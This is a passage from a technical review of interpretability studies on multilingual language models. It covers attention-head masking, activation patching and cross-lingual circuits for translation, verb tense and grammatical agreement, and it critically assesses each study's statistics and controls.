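Patel and colleagues next switched off 25 heads of each kind, chosen from the lists for the language being tested. The tests were mathematical word problems (MGSM), multiple-choice reasoning questions (MMLU-ProX), and two sets of questions whose answers appear in a passage (MLQA and XQuAD). Each cell gives the average over languages. Scores for MGSM and MMLU-ProX are accuracy in per cent, and those for MLQA and XQuAD are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer.

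| Test | Model | All heads on | Random off | Retrieval off | Retrieval-transition off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| MGSM | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| MMLU-ProX | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-ProX | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| MLQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| MLQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
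| XQuAD | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| XQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

In every row, removing the retrieval-transition heads did more harm on average than removing the retrieval heads, and reasoning suffered most. The pattern is less regular for individual languages. On MMLU-ProX, Qwen's accuracy without the retrieval-transition heads fell from 40.6% to 7.1% in German and from 33.0% to 3.9% in Afrikaans, but only from 42.6% to 30.6% in English. In Swahili, removing the retrieval heads did slightly more harm. Removing them also did more harm to Llama in Chinese on MMLU-ProX, and in German on both tests where the answer is in the passage.

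Each test used only one language, so Llama didn't have to translate anything. Yet switching off the heads found by having it answer in English from a Chinese text cut its accuracy on English word problems from 73.2% to 3.6%. Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reasons in a shared internal representation and needs these heads to turn the result into words, even in English.

A simpler possibility is that removing 25 important heads from the middle layers, where most of the retrieval-transition heads are, disrupts long reasoning for reasons unrelated to language. Patel and colleagues chose their comparison heads at random and don't describe matching them by layer, so the experiment can't rule this out. Removing 25 random heads also lowered Llama's score on the Swahili word problems by 20.8 points.

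The errors give some support to the language explanation. A language model sorted Qwen's new mistakes into incoherent text and fluent text with missing or wrong information. Among German MMLU-ProX questions that Qwen got wrong under both kinds of masking, 13% of the errors were incoherent when retrieval heads were masked, compared with 64% when retrieval-transition heads were masked. A human annotator agreed with the classification for 78% of a sample of 50 errors.

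The masking may also not switch the heads off completely. Patel and colleagues set all of a head's attention scores to −10⁹ before softmax, the step that turns scores into weights adding up to 1, and expect weights close to zero. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so equal scores produce equal weights. As written, the formula makes the head average over the whole context. The head can no longer pick out a particular token, but it still adds its output to the residual stream, which could itself harm the model's performance.

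### Heads used in translation

Experiments on translation are better controlled. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) scored heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B by how much they raised the probability of a correct translation when the model had read the matching source sentence. It covered all 56 translation directions between eight languages, including Turkish, Arabic and Hindi. In Llama, the most widely shared heads ranked in the top 20 for every direction.

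For each target language, they replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads with those heads' average outputs. To control for layer, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. BLEU fell about twice as much when they replaced the helpful heads. These heads also mattered for multiple-choice questions in a single language, though they had less effect on grammatical judgements. So at least some of the heads that serve many translation directions are also used for other tasks.

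Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, split translation into choosing the output language and preserving the meaning. They gave models example translations, then corrupted the examples by either mixing target languages or pairing sentences with unrelated ones. They call the heads that helped restore the correct output "language heads" in the first case and "translation heads" in the second. Each set was largely the same across 20 translation directions between English and ten other languages.

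Lasnier and colleagues removed the 1% of Gemma-3-12B's attention heads that ranked highest as language heads. The model could then no longer keep to the target language when translating from English. It still wrote English when translating into English, probably because English is its default.

The top language head produces clearly different outputs for most pairs of target languages, such as French and Swahili, but it performs the same function for both. It is a shared head that carries a language-specific signal, which complicates the distinction between shared and language-specific heads. The top translation head, by contrast, produces similar outputs across most directions.

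### English and Hindi, one head at a time

Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, uses the simplest design, switching off one head, measuring accuracy, and restoring the head before testing the next. The model was a compressed version of Aya-23-8B, and the test was 500 questions about short passages, in matching English and Hindi versions. GPT-3.5 marked the answers right or wrong. Naufil reports testing 384 heads (12 layers of 32), but the results tables cover 13 layers.

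Naufil sorts the heads into four types: those that affect only English, those that affect only Hindi, language-agnostic heads that affect both, and miscellaneous heads that affect neither. An effect can be an improvement or a decline. Naufil gives no minimum size for an effect, so we need to know how large a change could arise by chance.

If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n questions has a standard error of

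√[p(1 − p) / n]

For an accuracy of 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or two percentage points, so a single measurement could be four points too high or too low.

The difference between two runs on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions whose marks change affect it. Suppose switching off a useless head changes the mark on 24 questions, each as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The net change then has a standard deviation of √24, or about five questions (one percentage point). Chance alone could easily produce a change of up to two points, and about 19 of 384 useless heads would exceed that in each language.

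All four types would appear even if no head had any function. The 24 changes would cancel out exactly about 16% of the time. If the results in English and Hindi are independent, about 10 of the 384 heads would then appear to affect neither language, 52 only English, 52 only Hindi, and 270 both. These estimates depend on the figure of 24, which is an assumption. Naufil lists 12 miscellaneous heads and 31 English-only ones.

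Naufil's examples also suggest that small disturbances could change many of the model's answers. One question asks which kind of substance carries the greater risk, and the correct answer is insoluble uranium compounds. Switching off any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, made the model answer "soluble uranium compounds". The model was probably almost undecided between the two answers, since it is unlikely that all eight heads are specialised for this fact about uranium. For another question, switching off any one of five heads corrected a wrong answer.

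The sampling error is therefore too large for the labels of individual heads to be reliable, although some of the larger effects may be real. Running the test on another 500 questions would show which heads keep their label.

### Why the important heads are in different layers

Three of these studies examined Aya-23-8B, which has 32 layers, but their results don't point to the same part of it.

| Study | What makes a head important | Location |
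|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Helps predict Wikipedia text | Mostly lower layers |
| Brinton and colleagues | Makes the correct translation more likely | Layers 15–20 |
| Naufil | Changes accuracy on questions about a passage | Only upper layers tested |

Naufil left out the lower layers to save time, so that study can't show whether they matter for the questions. The other two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lower layers combine pieces of words into words and phrases, and all later processing uses the result. Damaging those layers probably raises the loss on almost every token, which would give their heads high LAHIS scores. Brinton and colleagues measured heads only at the position just after the source sentence, so they would miss most of the processing that happens while the model reads the sentence.

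Patel and colleagues' scores separate two stages in the same way. In Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of the top 50 retrieval heads are in the last three of 28 layers, while the top retrieval-transition heads are mostly in layers 14 to 23. A head that copies a token can add it to the residual stream just before the output, but a head that retrieves an English word when the answer must be in German probably has to act earlier, so that later layers can translate it.

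Even two studies of translation can disagree about which heads matter in the same model. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked heads in Llama-2-7B by their effect on translating single words from English to Chinese. Lasnier and colleagues applied their own method to the same model and translation direction. They classified four of the earlier study's top five heads as language heads, but found that the head it ranked first had almost no effect.

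Similarly, in *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of heads that match source tokens to target tokens. The set is consistent across language pairs, and removing these heads sharply reduces translation quality. Lasnier and colleagues compared these heads with their own for one Qwen model and found no overlap. Both sets may still be shared across languages, so the lack of overlap is not evidence against sharing.

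The layer positions may not be the same in newer models. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many leading open-weight models now use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. The other layers are recurrent, which means they compress earlier text into a running state and don't attend to individual tokens. In models with ordinary attention in every layer, the representations of different languages gradually become more alike towards the middle layers. In the hybrid models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested, this similarity changes abruptly around the layers with ordinary attention, especially the first. A retrieval score depends on attention to particular tokens, so it could be used to find heads only in the layers with ordinary attention.

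### How the cut-off affects sharing

The language-general heads make up 5% of heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 1% in Aya-23-8B, but this difference comes almost entirely from the length of the lists Liu and colleagues started from. For each language, they took the top 19% of heads in Llama and the top 4% in Aya. In both models, about a quarter of each language's list was common to all ten languages.

The 117 heads that copy in all five languages are 57.6% of Qwen's retrieval heads but only 15% of all its heads. A stricter threshold than 0.01 would change both figures.

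Patel and colleagues report one comparison at several cut-offs, between Qwen's top retrieval heads and its top retrieval-transition heads, both for English. The table shows how many heads the two lists share and how many random lists would share. The comparison covers two functions in one language rather than one function in two languages, but the overlap is calculated the same way.

| Heads on each list | Heads in common | Expected by chance |
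|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 (13%) | 0.3 |
| 25 | 10 (40%) | 0.8 |
| 50 | 26 (52%) | 3.2 |
| 100 | 63 (63%) | 12.8 |

The two functions look almost separate at a cut-off of 15 heads and mostly shared at 100, but the overlap relative to chance is greatest at 25 and smallest at 100. The masking results also depend on the cut-off. When 15 heads were masked instead of 25, Llama's score on the word problems fell by only 2 points for the retrieval heads, compared with 37.9 for the retrieval-transition heads. With 50 masked, the drops were 47.6 and 58.2 points.

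The fraction of shared heads also depends on how many languages are tested. Each added language can only shrink the set of heads common to all of them and enlarge the set found in at least one. When Patel and colleagues tested Qwen on seven languages, including Hindi and Arabic, the fraction of shared heads fell. Some of that fall would have happened whichever languages were added, so percentages for five and ten languages can't be compared directly.

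## Activation patching on the same task in two languages

Switching off a head removes everything it contributes, including information unrelated to the task. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt, so only the information that distinguishes the two prompts changes. Researchers have used it to identify the circuits for the same task in two languages and compare them. The two main studies are by Zhang and colleagues, on English and Chinese, and by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, on English and Spanish.

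### Three runs of the model

Patching needs a pair of prompts. For the name puzzle, the clean prompt could be "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt repeats the other name, "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Mary gave a drink to", so the answer becomes "Susan". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

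1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its logits.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the stored output from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Susan". To compare heads, researchers convert it into a recovery score:

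recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so patching this one head closes 60% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Repeating the patched run for every head shows which heads matter.

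A positive score doesn't always mean that the head carries the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model, and they suggest checking each answer's logit separately. In the example above, a patch that left the model with no preference between the names would raise the logit difference to 0, a recovery of 2/5, or 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference more than probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

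The choice of corrupted prompt determines which heads patching can detect. Both prompts above contain a repeated name, so a head that signals only that some name occurs twice would behave identically in both and score 0. A corrupted prompt with three different names would reveal it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation would show where the model stores the language of the text, while patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" would show where it handles the landmark. To compare circuits across languages, researchers therefore patch between two English prompts, then between two prompts in the other language, and check whether the same heads matter.

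Researchers can patch in either direction, copying a component's clean output into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, or copying its corrupted output into a clean run to test whether the clean output was necessary.

Whether researchers corrupt a head's output in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted run can change which heads look shared. If a backup head compensates for a shared head only in English, corrupting the shared head's output harms performance only in Chinese. The shared head then looks specific to Chinese, as it can with pruning, although restoring its output would help in both languages. Restoring can mislead when English needs two heads, A and B, together but Chinese needs only A. Restoring A alone then helps only in Chinese, even though corrupting A would harm performance in both languages.

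### Paths, gradients and information flow

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, which may reach the output directly or through other heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate direct from indirect effects. It changes a head's output only along the path to one receiver, such as the final logits or a particular later head. Researchers first find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that feed into those, and continue back to the input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to any set of paths.

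Patching is slow because it takes one run per component per prompt, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing them all on 50 prompts takes 7,200 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates the results from a gradient instead:

LD_patched ≈ LD_corrupted + (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂LD/∂a

Here a is the head's output, and the derivative comes from the corrupted run. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of these methods, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to cover every component. Fifty prompts therefore require 150 passes.

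The formula assumes that the logit difference changes linearly as the output moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to the connections between components and compared the estimates with the results of real patching. The estimates agreed only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Hanna and colleagues later reduced this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

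Some tasks have no suitable corrupted prompt. For these, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, offer a method that needs only a single run on the original prompt. The residual stream is a sum of vectors from different heads and MLPs, and the method gives each vector z credit according to how close it is to the sum y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector's importance is its share of the total proximity. If the vectors are single numbers, 7 and 3, their sum is 10 and their importances are 0.7 and 0.3. If they are 12 and −2, the sum is still 10, but the importances are 1 and 0. A contribution that opposes the sum can therefore have an importance of zero, even if it matters for the answer.

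The method starts at the final position and traces every contribution above a chosen threshold back towards the input. This took 5 seconds on 50 name-puzzle prompts, while an automated search based on patching took 8 minutes. However, the method finds every head that contributed to the prediction, including heads that the model uses for almost any sentence.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
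|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Paired prompts and one run per head per prompt | Whether an effect is direct |
| Path patching | Paired prompts and separate runs for each link | Anything that the two prompts have in common |
| Attribution patching | Paired prompts and gradients | Effects that don't follow a straight line |
| Information flow routes | One run per prompt | Which heads are specific to the task |

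### The name puzzle in English and Chinese

Wang and colleagues mapped the original circuit for the name puzzle in GPT-2 small. It has 26 heads in seven groups, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "Susan", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Susan) bring this signal to the final position, where it turns the attention of the third group, the name movers, away from "Susan". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the head's five most promoted tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

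Two smaller groups detect the repeated name in another way. A further group lowers the score of the correct name, possibly to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. The last group, the backup heads, copies the name only when the usual name movers are switched off.

Zhang and colleagues took 15 sentence templates for this task, translated them into Chinese with ChatGPT and had native speakers check the translations. They then ran information flow routes in BLOOM-560M on 50 prompts per language and recorded how often each head's contribution exceeded 0.03. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the name puzzle, and 0.48 between the English name puzzle and an English past-tense task. Squaring the correlations shows that the English name-puzzle frequencies account for about 52% of the variation in the Chinese ones, but only 23% of the variation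 in the past-tense ones.

The past-tense task is an imperfect control. The Chinese prompts are translations of the English ones, so they have the same two-part structure, with two names at the start and a repeated name later. The past-tense prompts are shorter and contain no names. Some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.48 may come from prompt layout rather than from the puzzle. Prompts with the same layout but three different names would be a better control because they contain no puzzle to solve.

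Zhang and colleagues also ran path patching separately in each language and tested what the important heads do. For example, they gave the model sequences of random tokens and checked whether the duplicate-token heads attended to earlier copies of the same token. Most heads had the same role in English and Chinese. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that BLOOM uses largely the same heads for the same steps. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a head's output from an English prompt would work in a Chinese prompt.

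GPT-2 small and CPM were trained separately but follow the same steps. CPM is much weaker at the task, with the correct name as its top prediction for 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2. It still has an S-inhibition head, and switching this head off made the name movers promote both names instead of only the correct one.

### Past tense, which only English marks on the verb

The second experiment by Zhang and colleagues uses a task that differs between the languages. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", the next word should be "walked". In the Chinese translation, the verb has the same form in both sentences. The model has to find the verb and copy it in both languages, but in English it also has to put it in the past tense.

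The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B because BLOOM's top prediction was correct for only 13% of the Chinese prompts. The test set had 62 verbs, each a single token in both languages.

Three heads in layer 21 do the copying in both languages. They promote the verb from the prompt, along with its other forms and words of similar meaning. Switching them off lowered the correct verb in the model's ranking of possible next tokens by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese.

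Heads 4 and 5 of layer 19 handle tense. They promote past-tense words in general, such as "was" and "were". Head 4 was often active in English but not in Chinese. Switching both heads off moved present-tense English verbs up the ranking by 83 places on average but left the correct past-tense verbs roughly where they were. The heads therefore seem mainly to suppress the wrong form.

These heads also promote Chinese verbs followed by 了, which marks a completed action, so what they represent is not limited to English. They might well be active in Chinese sentences that need this marker, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They could search for the heads only in English, because path patching needs two prompts with different correct answers, and in Chinese the correct verb is the same in both.

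The clearest difference between the languages came from the MLPs in the last four layers:

| Measure | All MLPs on | Late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|
| English: past form scores above present form | 97.44% | 47.44% |
| English: correct verb is the top prediction | 58.06% | 17.74% |
| Chinese: correct verb is the top prediction | 25.08% | 24.19% |

The first row has no Chinese equivalent because Chinese has no second verb form to compare. The English figure of 47% is about what guessing between two forms would give. Without the late MLPs, the model still promotes the right verb but no longer reliably favors the correct form. In one example, "visited" fell one place in the ranking, while "visit", "visits" and two Chinese words for "visit" moved towards the top.

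The Chinese figures need care because the baseline is so low. Zhang and colleagues report it as both 25.08% and 25.81%, but only 25.81% corresponds to a whole number of verbs, 16 out of 62. The fall to 24.19% is then a loss of one verb. In English, the model went from 36 correct verbs to 11. If the late MLPs had mattered as much in Chinese, the model would have lost about 11 of its 16 correct verbs, so the difference between the languages is probably real. But the comparison covers only the quarter of Chinese verbs that the model could already predict.

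The experiment also can't separate the effect of the language from that of the task. The model had to change the verb in English but not in Chinese, so the late MLPs may be involved in inflection rather than in processing English specifically. It would help to test an English prompt that needs only copying, such as "On Mondays I walk. On Tuesdays I also", or a second language that changes its verbs.

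### Subject number in English and Spanish

English and Spanish both change the verb to match the number of the subject. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied sentences in which other words separate the subject from the verb. In one English pair, the subject is "executive" or "executives" and the verb should be "has" or "have". They used activation patching to trace how Gemma 2B carries the subject's number to the verb.

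In the early layers, replacing the residual stream at the subject noun was enough to change the predicted verb. At layer 13, the information moved to the final position, mainly through head 7 of that layer (L13H7). A head in layer 17 also contributed, and a third head made the correct verb less likely.

The MLP in layer 13 then uses the signal from L13H7. Most of its effect on the verb comes from one neuron, number 2069. In Gemma, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers that it computes from the residual stream x:

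neuron = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

Here g is a fixed function, and w_gate and w_in are weights learned in training. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied the head's output by w_in, the result was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A positive neuron value promotes "are" and "were", and a negative value promotes "is", "has" and "was".

Patching on the Spanish sentences gave almost the same results as in English. L13H7 again had the largest effect of any head, and the two heads in layer 17 had effects in the same directions as before. The main difference was that the MLP in layer 17 contributed more than in English. Neuron 1138 in that MLP responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

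This neuron may correct a flaw in neuron 2069. When the subject is singular, neuron 2069 promotes "is" and "has" but also a few plural verbs from other languages, such as the Spanish "continúan" and the Italian "sembrano". Neuron 1138 correctly promotes those two verbs when the subject is plural. English and Spanish would then share the head and its number signal but use partly different neurons to turn that signal into words.

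The most direct evidence for a shared signal is an experiment in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the English number direction to the head's output in Spanish sentences. They used separate validation sentences to choose the strength of the change. For one sentence, the change replaced the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" in the model's top ten predictions with the plural forms "son" and "eran".

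General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this result. Damage would tend to shrink the logit difference between the singular and plural verbs towards zero, but here the difference changed sign. Adding the direction also made verbs plural and subtracting it made them singular, which random disruption wouldn't do.

Two other Gemma models gave similar maps, though the evidence is less complete. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the English direction turned plural Spanish verbs singular. After singular subjects, however, it only weakened the preference for singular verbs. Steering could also have this effect by damaging the model's computation, so this half of the result is less convincing. In Gemma 7B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a corresponding head whose output separates singular from plural along one direction, but they report no steering experiment. All three models come from Google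 and probably share much of their training text, so they are not fully independent tests. Later studies of agreement cover more languages and models.

### Results that depend on the prompts

Both bilingual studies use single-token words, which makes patching easier because the two prompts line up position by position and the logit difference compares one token with another. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose Gemma partly because its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens includes many whole words from languages other than English, but they still had to remove the Spanish words that were split into several tokens.

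Restricting the task to single-token words favours common words and languages that are well represented in the vocabulary. When a word is split into several tokens, the model first has to combine them, perhaps with different heads in each language. Circuits may therefore look more similar on single-token words than they would on ordinary text.

The comparison prompt can matter just as much. Ferrando and Voita tested a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. When the year in the comparison prompt ended in 01, nearly all the heads important for the task were important there too, so the comparison didn't single them out. When it ended in 00, the heads that compare numbers stood out. Changing one digit changed which heads looked specific to the task, and translating a prompt usually changes much more than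 one digit.

Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Some studies add random noise to the representation of a word instead of replacing it with another word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on the name puzzle in GPT-2 small and found that they identified different heads. When measured by logit difference, each method detected only one of the three known name movers. They recommend replacing words, because noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data. They also conclude that finding the full circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

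### How stable automated searches are

Automated circuit discovery scores every connection in a model, averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tested how much the result depends on which prompts are sampled. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For gradient estimates of the effect, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

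Averaging reduces this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√50, or about 7% of the mean. A connection with a large effect will almost always make the list, but one near the cut-off may be included for one sample of prompts and left out for the next.

Across three models and three tasks, circuits from resampled versions of the same dataset had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. Circuits from paraphrased prompts were more alike, at 0.80. Search settings can matter even more. In one Llama model, some combinations gave circuits whose similarity to the typical circuit was below 0.1. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity under resampling is above 0.8.

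Suppose an automated search finds a similarity of 0.5 between an English and a Chinese circuit. If the circuits it finds from two samples of English prompts have a similarity of only 0.56, then 0.5 is almost as high as could be expected across languages, and it would be wrong to conclude that half of the circuit is language-specific.

This problem probably affects the number circuit in Gemma very little, because that circuit depends mainly on one head with a large effect, and the steering experiment confirms that head's function. The problem is more likely to affect the name-puzzle circuit in BLOOM, which has many heads, some with small effects. A head that appears only in the English circuit may have narrowly missed the cut-off in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the circuit changes with a new sample of prompts.

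### The same heads with different signals

Even a stable list of shared heads doesn't show that they work in the same way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined the signals that make each head attend where it does. A head's attention score between two positions depends on a matrix Ω:

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d is the residual stream at the position that receives information, and x_s is the residual stream at the position that the head attends to. Franco and colleagues split Ω into pairs of directions. The head attends strongly when x_d has a large component along one direction in a pair and x_s has a large component along the other. They define a signal as what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. To find the signals responsible for a head's attention, they remove signals one at a time,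 starting with the most important, until the attention falls below a threshold.

They first applied this to English name puzzles in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. Head 9 of layer 9, one of the name movers, appeared in both groups, but the signals that directed its attention were very different and pointed in partly opposite directions. When the correct name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A comparison of head lists would have missed this difference and counted the head as a perfect match.

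Franco and colleagues then tested the multilingual model mGPT on 800 name puzzles in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the heads and MLPs were active in all four languages. When the comparison also included the signals, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits grouped by language and showed no clear grouping by name order.

More closely related languages had more similar circuits. In mGPT, the distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their syntactic distance at 0.83 and with their distance in the language family tree at 0.88. The figures for Gemma 2 2B were 0.80 and 0.84. However, four languages give only six pairs. With six independent points, a correlation stronger than 0.81, positive or negative, arises by chance about one time in twenty, and Franco and colleagues tried six measures of language distance. They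 describe the result as suggestive.

These findings do not necessarily conflict with those of Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who found a number signal that works in both English and Spanish, including in Gemma 2 2B. Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked at what one head writes, while Franco and colleagues looked at what directs the attention of many heads. Franco and colleagues also used a strict measure, in which two signals match only if they link the same components along the same direction. Similar signals that use neighbouring directions count as different, even if later heads would respond to both in the same way. Researchers could test this by putting a signal from one language into a prompt in another, as has since been done with the representations of whole concepts.

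## Grammatical agreement compared across many languages

Gemma uses the same attention head and number signal for verb agreement in English and Spanish, but comparing two languages can't show why. The two have similar grammars, the same alphabet, many words of common origin and plenty of training text, and any of these could explain the sharing. To separate the explanations, researchers need to compare many languages, including pairs that share only one of these features.

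Agreement suits a comparison across languages because they mark it in very different ways. In the present tense, Spanish verbs change with almost every subject, English verbs add an ending only in the third person singular, and Swedish verbs don't change at all ("jag talar", "han talar" and "de talar" mean "I speak", "he speaks" and "they speak").

### Counting shared neurons

Early comparisons focused on neurons. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) studied mBERT and XGLM, a multilingual model that generates text. They gave one neuron at a time the activation it would have if the subject were plural instead of singular, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the plural verb. For each language and sentence type, they listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects. In XGLM, the lists for different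 languages overlapped more than expected by chance, but much less than the lists for different sentence types in one language. In mBERT, most overlaps between languages were not statistically significant.

These lists may be too short to show how much the languages share, since thirty neurons are about 0.1% of XGLM's total. When Mueller and colleagues changed many neurons together, the effect on simple sentences was largest with 16% to 38% of the neurons changed, depending on the language.

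Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, covered 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, such as number, case and tense. They trained classifiers to read each category from the last layer of mBERT or XLM-R, then picked the 50 most informative entries of the vector for each language. On average, two languages shared about 10 of their 50 entries (20%), roughly three times the 3.3 expected by chance in a vector with 768 entries. The overlap was greater between closely related languages and between languages with a lot of training text. The classifiers show that these entries contain grammatical information, but not that the model uses it.

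*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison, covering 90 languages. For each language, the researchers found the 1% of residual-stream entries in Gemma-3-4B that best distinguished correct from incorrect verb agreement. The overlap between two languages ranged from 0% to 72%, with the highest between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Randomly chosen sets of entries would overlap by 1%. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, overlap increased with grammatical similarity.

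Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared several kinds of agreement together and found an average overlap of 10% between English and Russian but only 2% between English and Chinese. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the Chinese tests covered pronouns and the classifiers that go with nouns. The low figure may reflect differences in the tasks as well as the languages. Switching off the entries found for English lowered Gemma's accuracy in English by 21 percentage points on average, but they did not run a matching test of whether the shared entries matter in both languages.

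### Conjugating a verb in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues used activation patching to compare attention heads in six models from five families: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. They started with 34 languages and translated one prompt template into each. For example, an English prompt is "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which the model should continue with "speaks". The corrupted prompt has a different pronoun, such as "I". They tested four pronoun contrasts, each in both directions: "I" and singular "you", "I" and "he", "we" and "they", and "he" and "they".

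Two filters removed prompts. The first applied to languages that inflect the verb and required the two verb forms to differ only in their last token. The Spanish "meto" and "metes" ("I put" and "you put") pass because they split into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", so the model reads "met" in both runs and only has to predict the ending. "Conozco" and "conoces" ("I know" and "you know") fail because they split in different places. The second filter removed prompts that the model answered incorrectly.

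A language stayed in a model's results if at least 50 prompts remained. This left 24 languages that inflect the verb in these contrasts, four that don't (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English. Gidi and colleagues then scored every head in two ways, using 50 prompts per contrast.

Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit of the right token when the head's clean output replaces its corrupted one:

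M_target = (1/n) Σ_i [L_patched,i(y_i) − L_corrupted,i(y_i)]

Here n is the number of prompts, y_i is the right token for prompt i, and L is its logit.

Minimal-pair recovery is the usual recovery score for patching, based on the logit difference between the right ending and the wrong one.

If a head raises the logits of "o" and "es" by 2 each, its target-logit recovery is 2, but its minimal-pair recovery is 0 because it doesn't help the model choose between them. Minimal-pair recovery is therefore a better measure of agreement, but it needs two different endings. In Swedish, "talar" is right with every pronoun, so only target-logit recovery can be measured.

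To compare two languages, Gidi and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the languages' absolute scores for the same model, contrast and patching direction.

### Languages that inflect the verb

The correlation between two inflecting languages averaged 0.59 under minimal-pair recovery. The average was positive for every contrast and direction, with the lowest (0.50) for "they" to "we" and the highest (0.69) for "I" to "you". Individual comparisons varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Target-logit recovery gave lower and more variable correlations, perhaps because it also counts heads that raise both forms.

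In all six models, target-logit scores were more similar between two inflecting languages than between an inflecting language and a non-inflecting one. Gidi and colleagues conclude that languages share heads when they require the same grammatical operation.

Noise could also produce part of this difference. Changing the pronoun in a Swedish prompt may barely affect the logit of "talar", which leaves little for any head to restore. Small, noisy scores correlate weakly with anything, even if the languages use the same heads. The non-inflecting languages also had fairly low correlations with one another, even though half of the possible pairs are between Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which are very closely related. Comparing scores from two halves of the Swedish prompts would show how much of this is noise.

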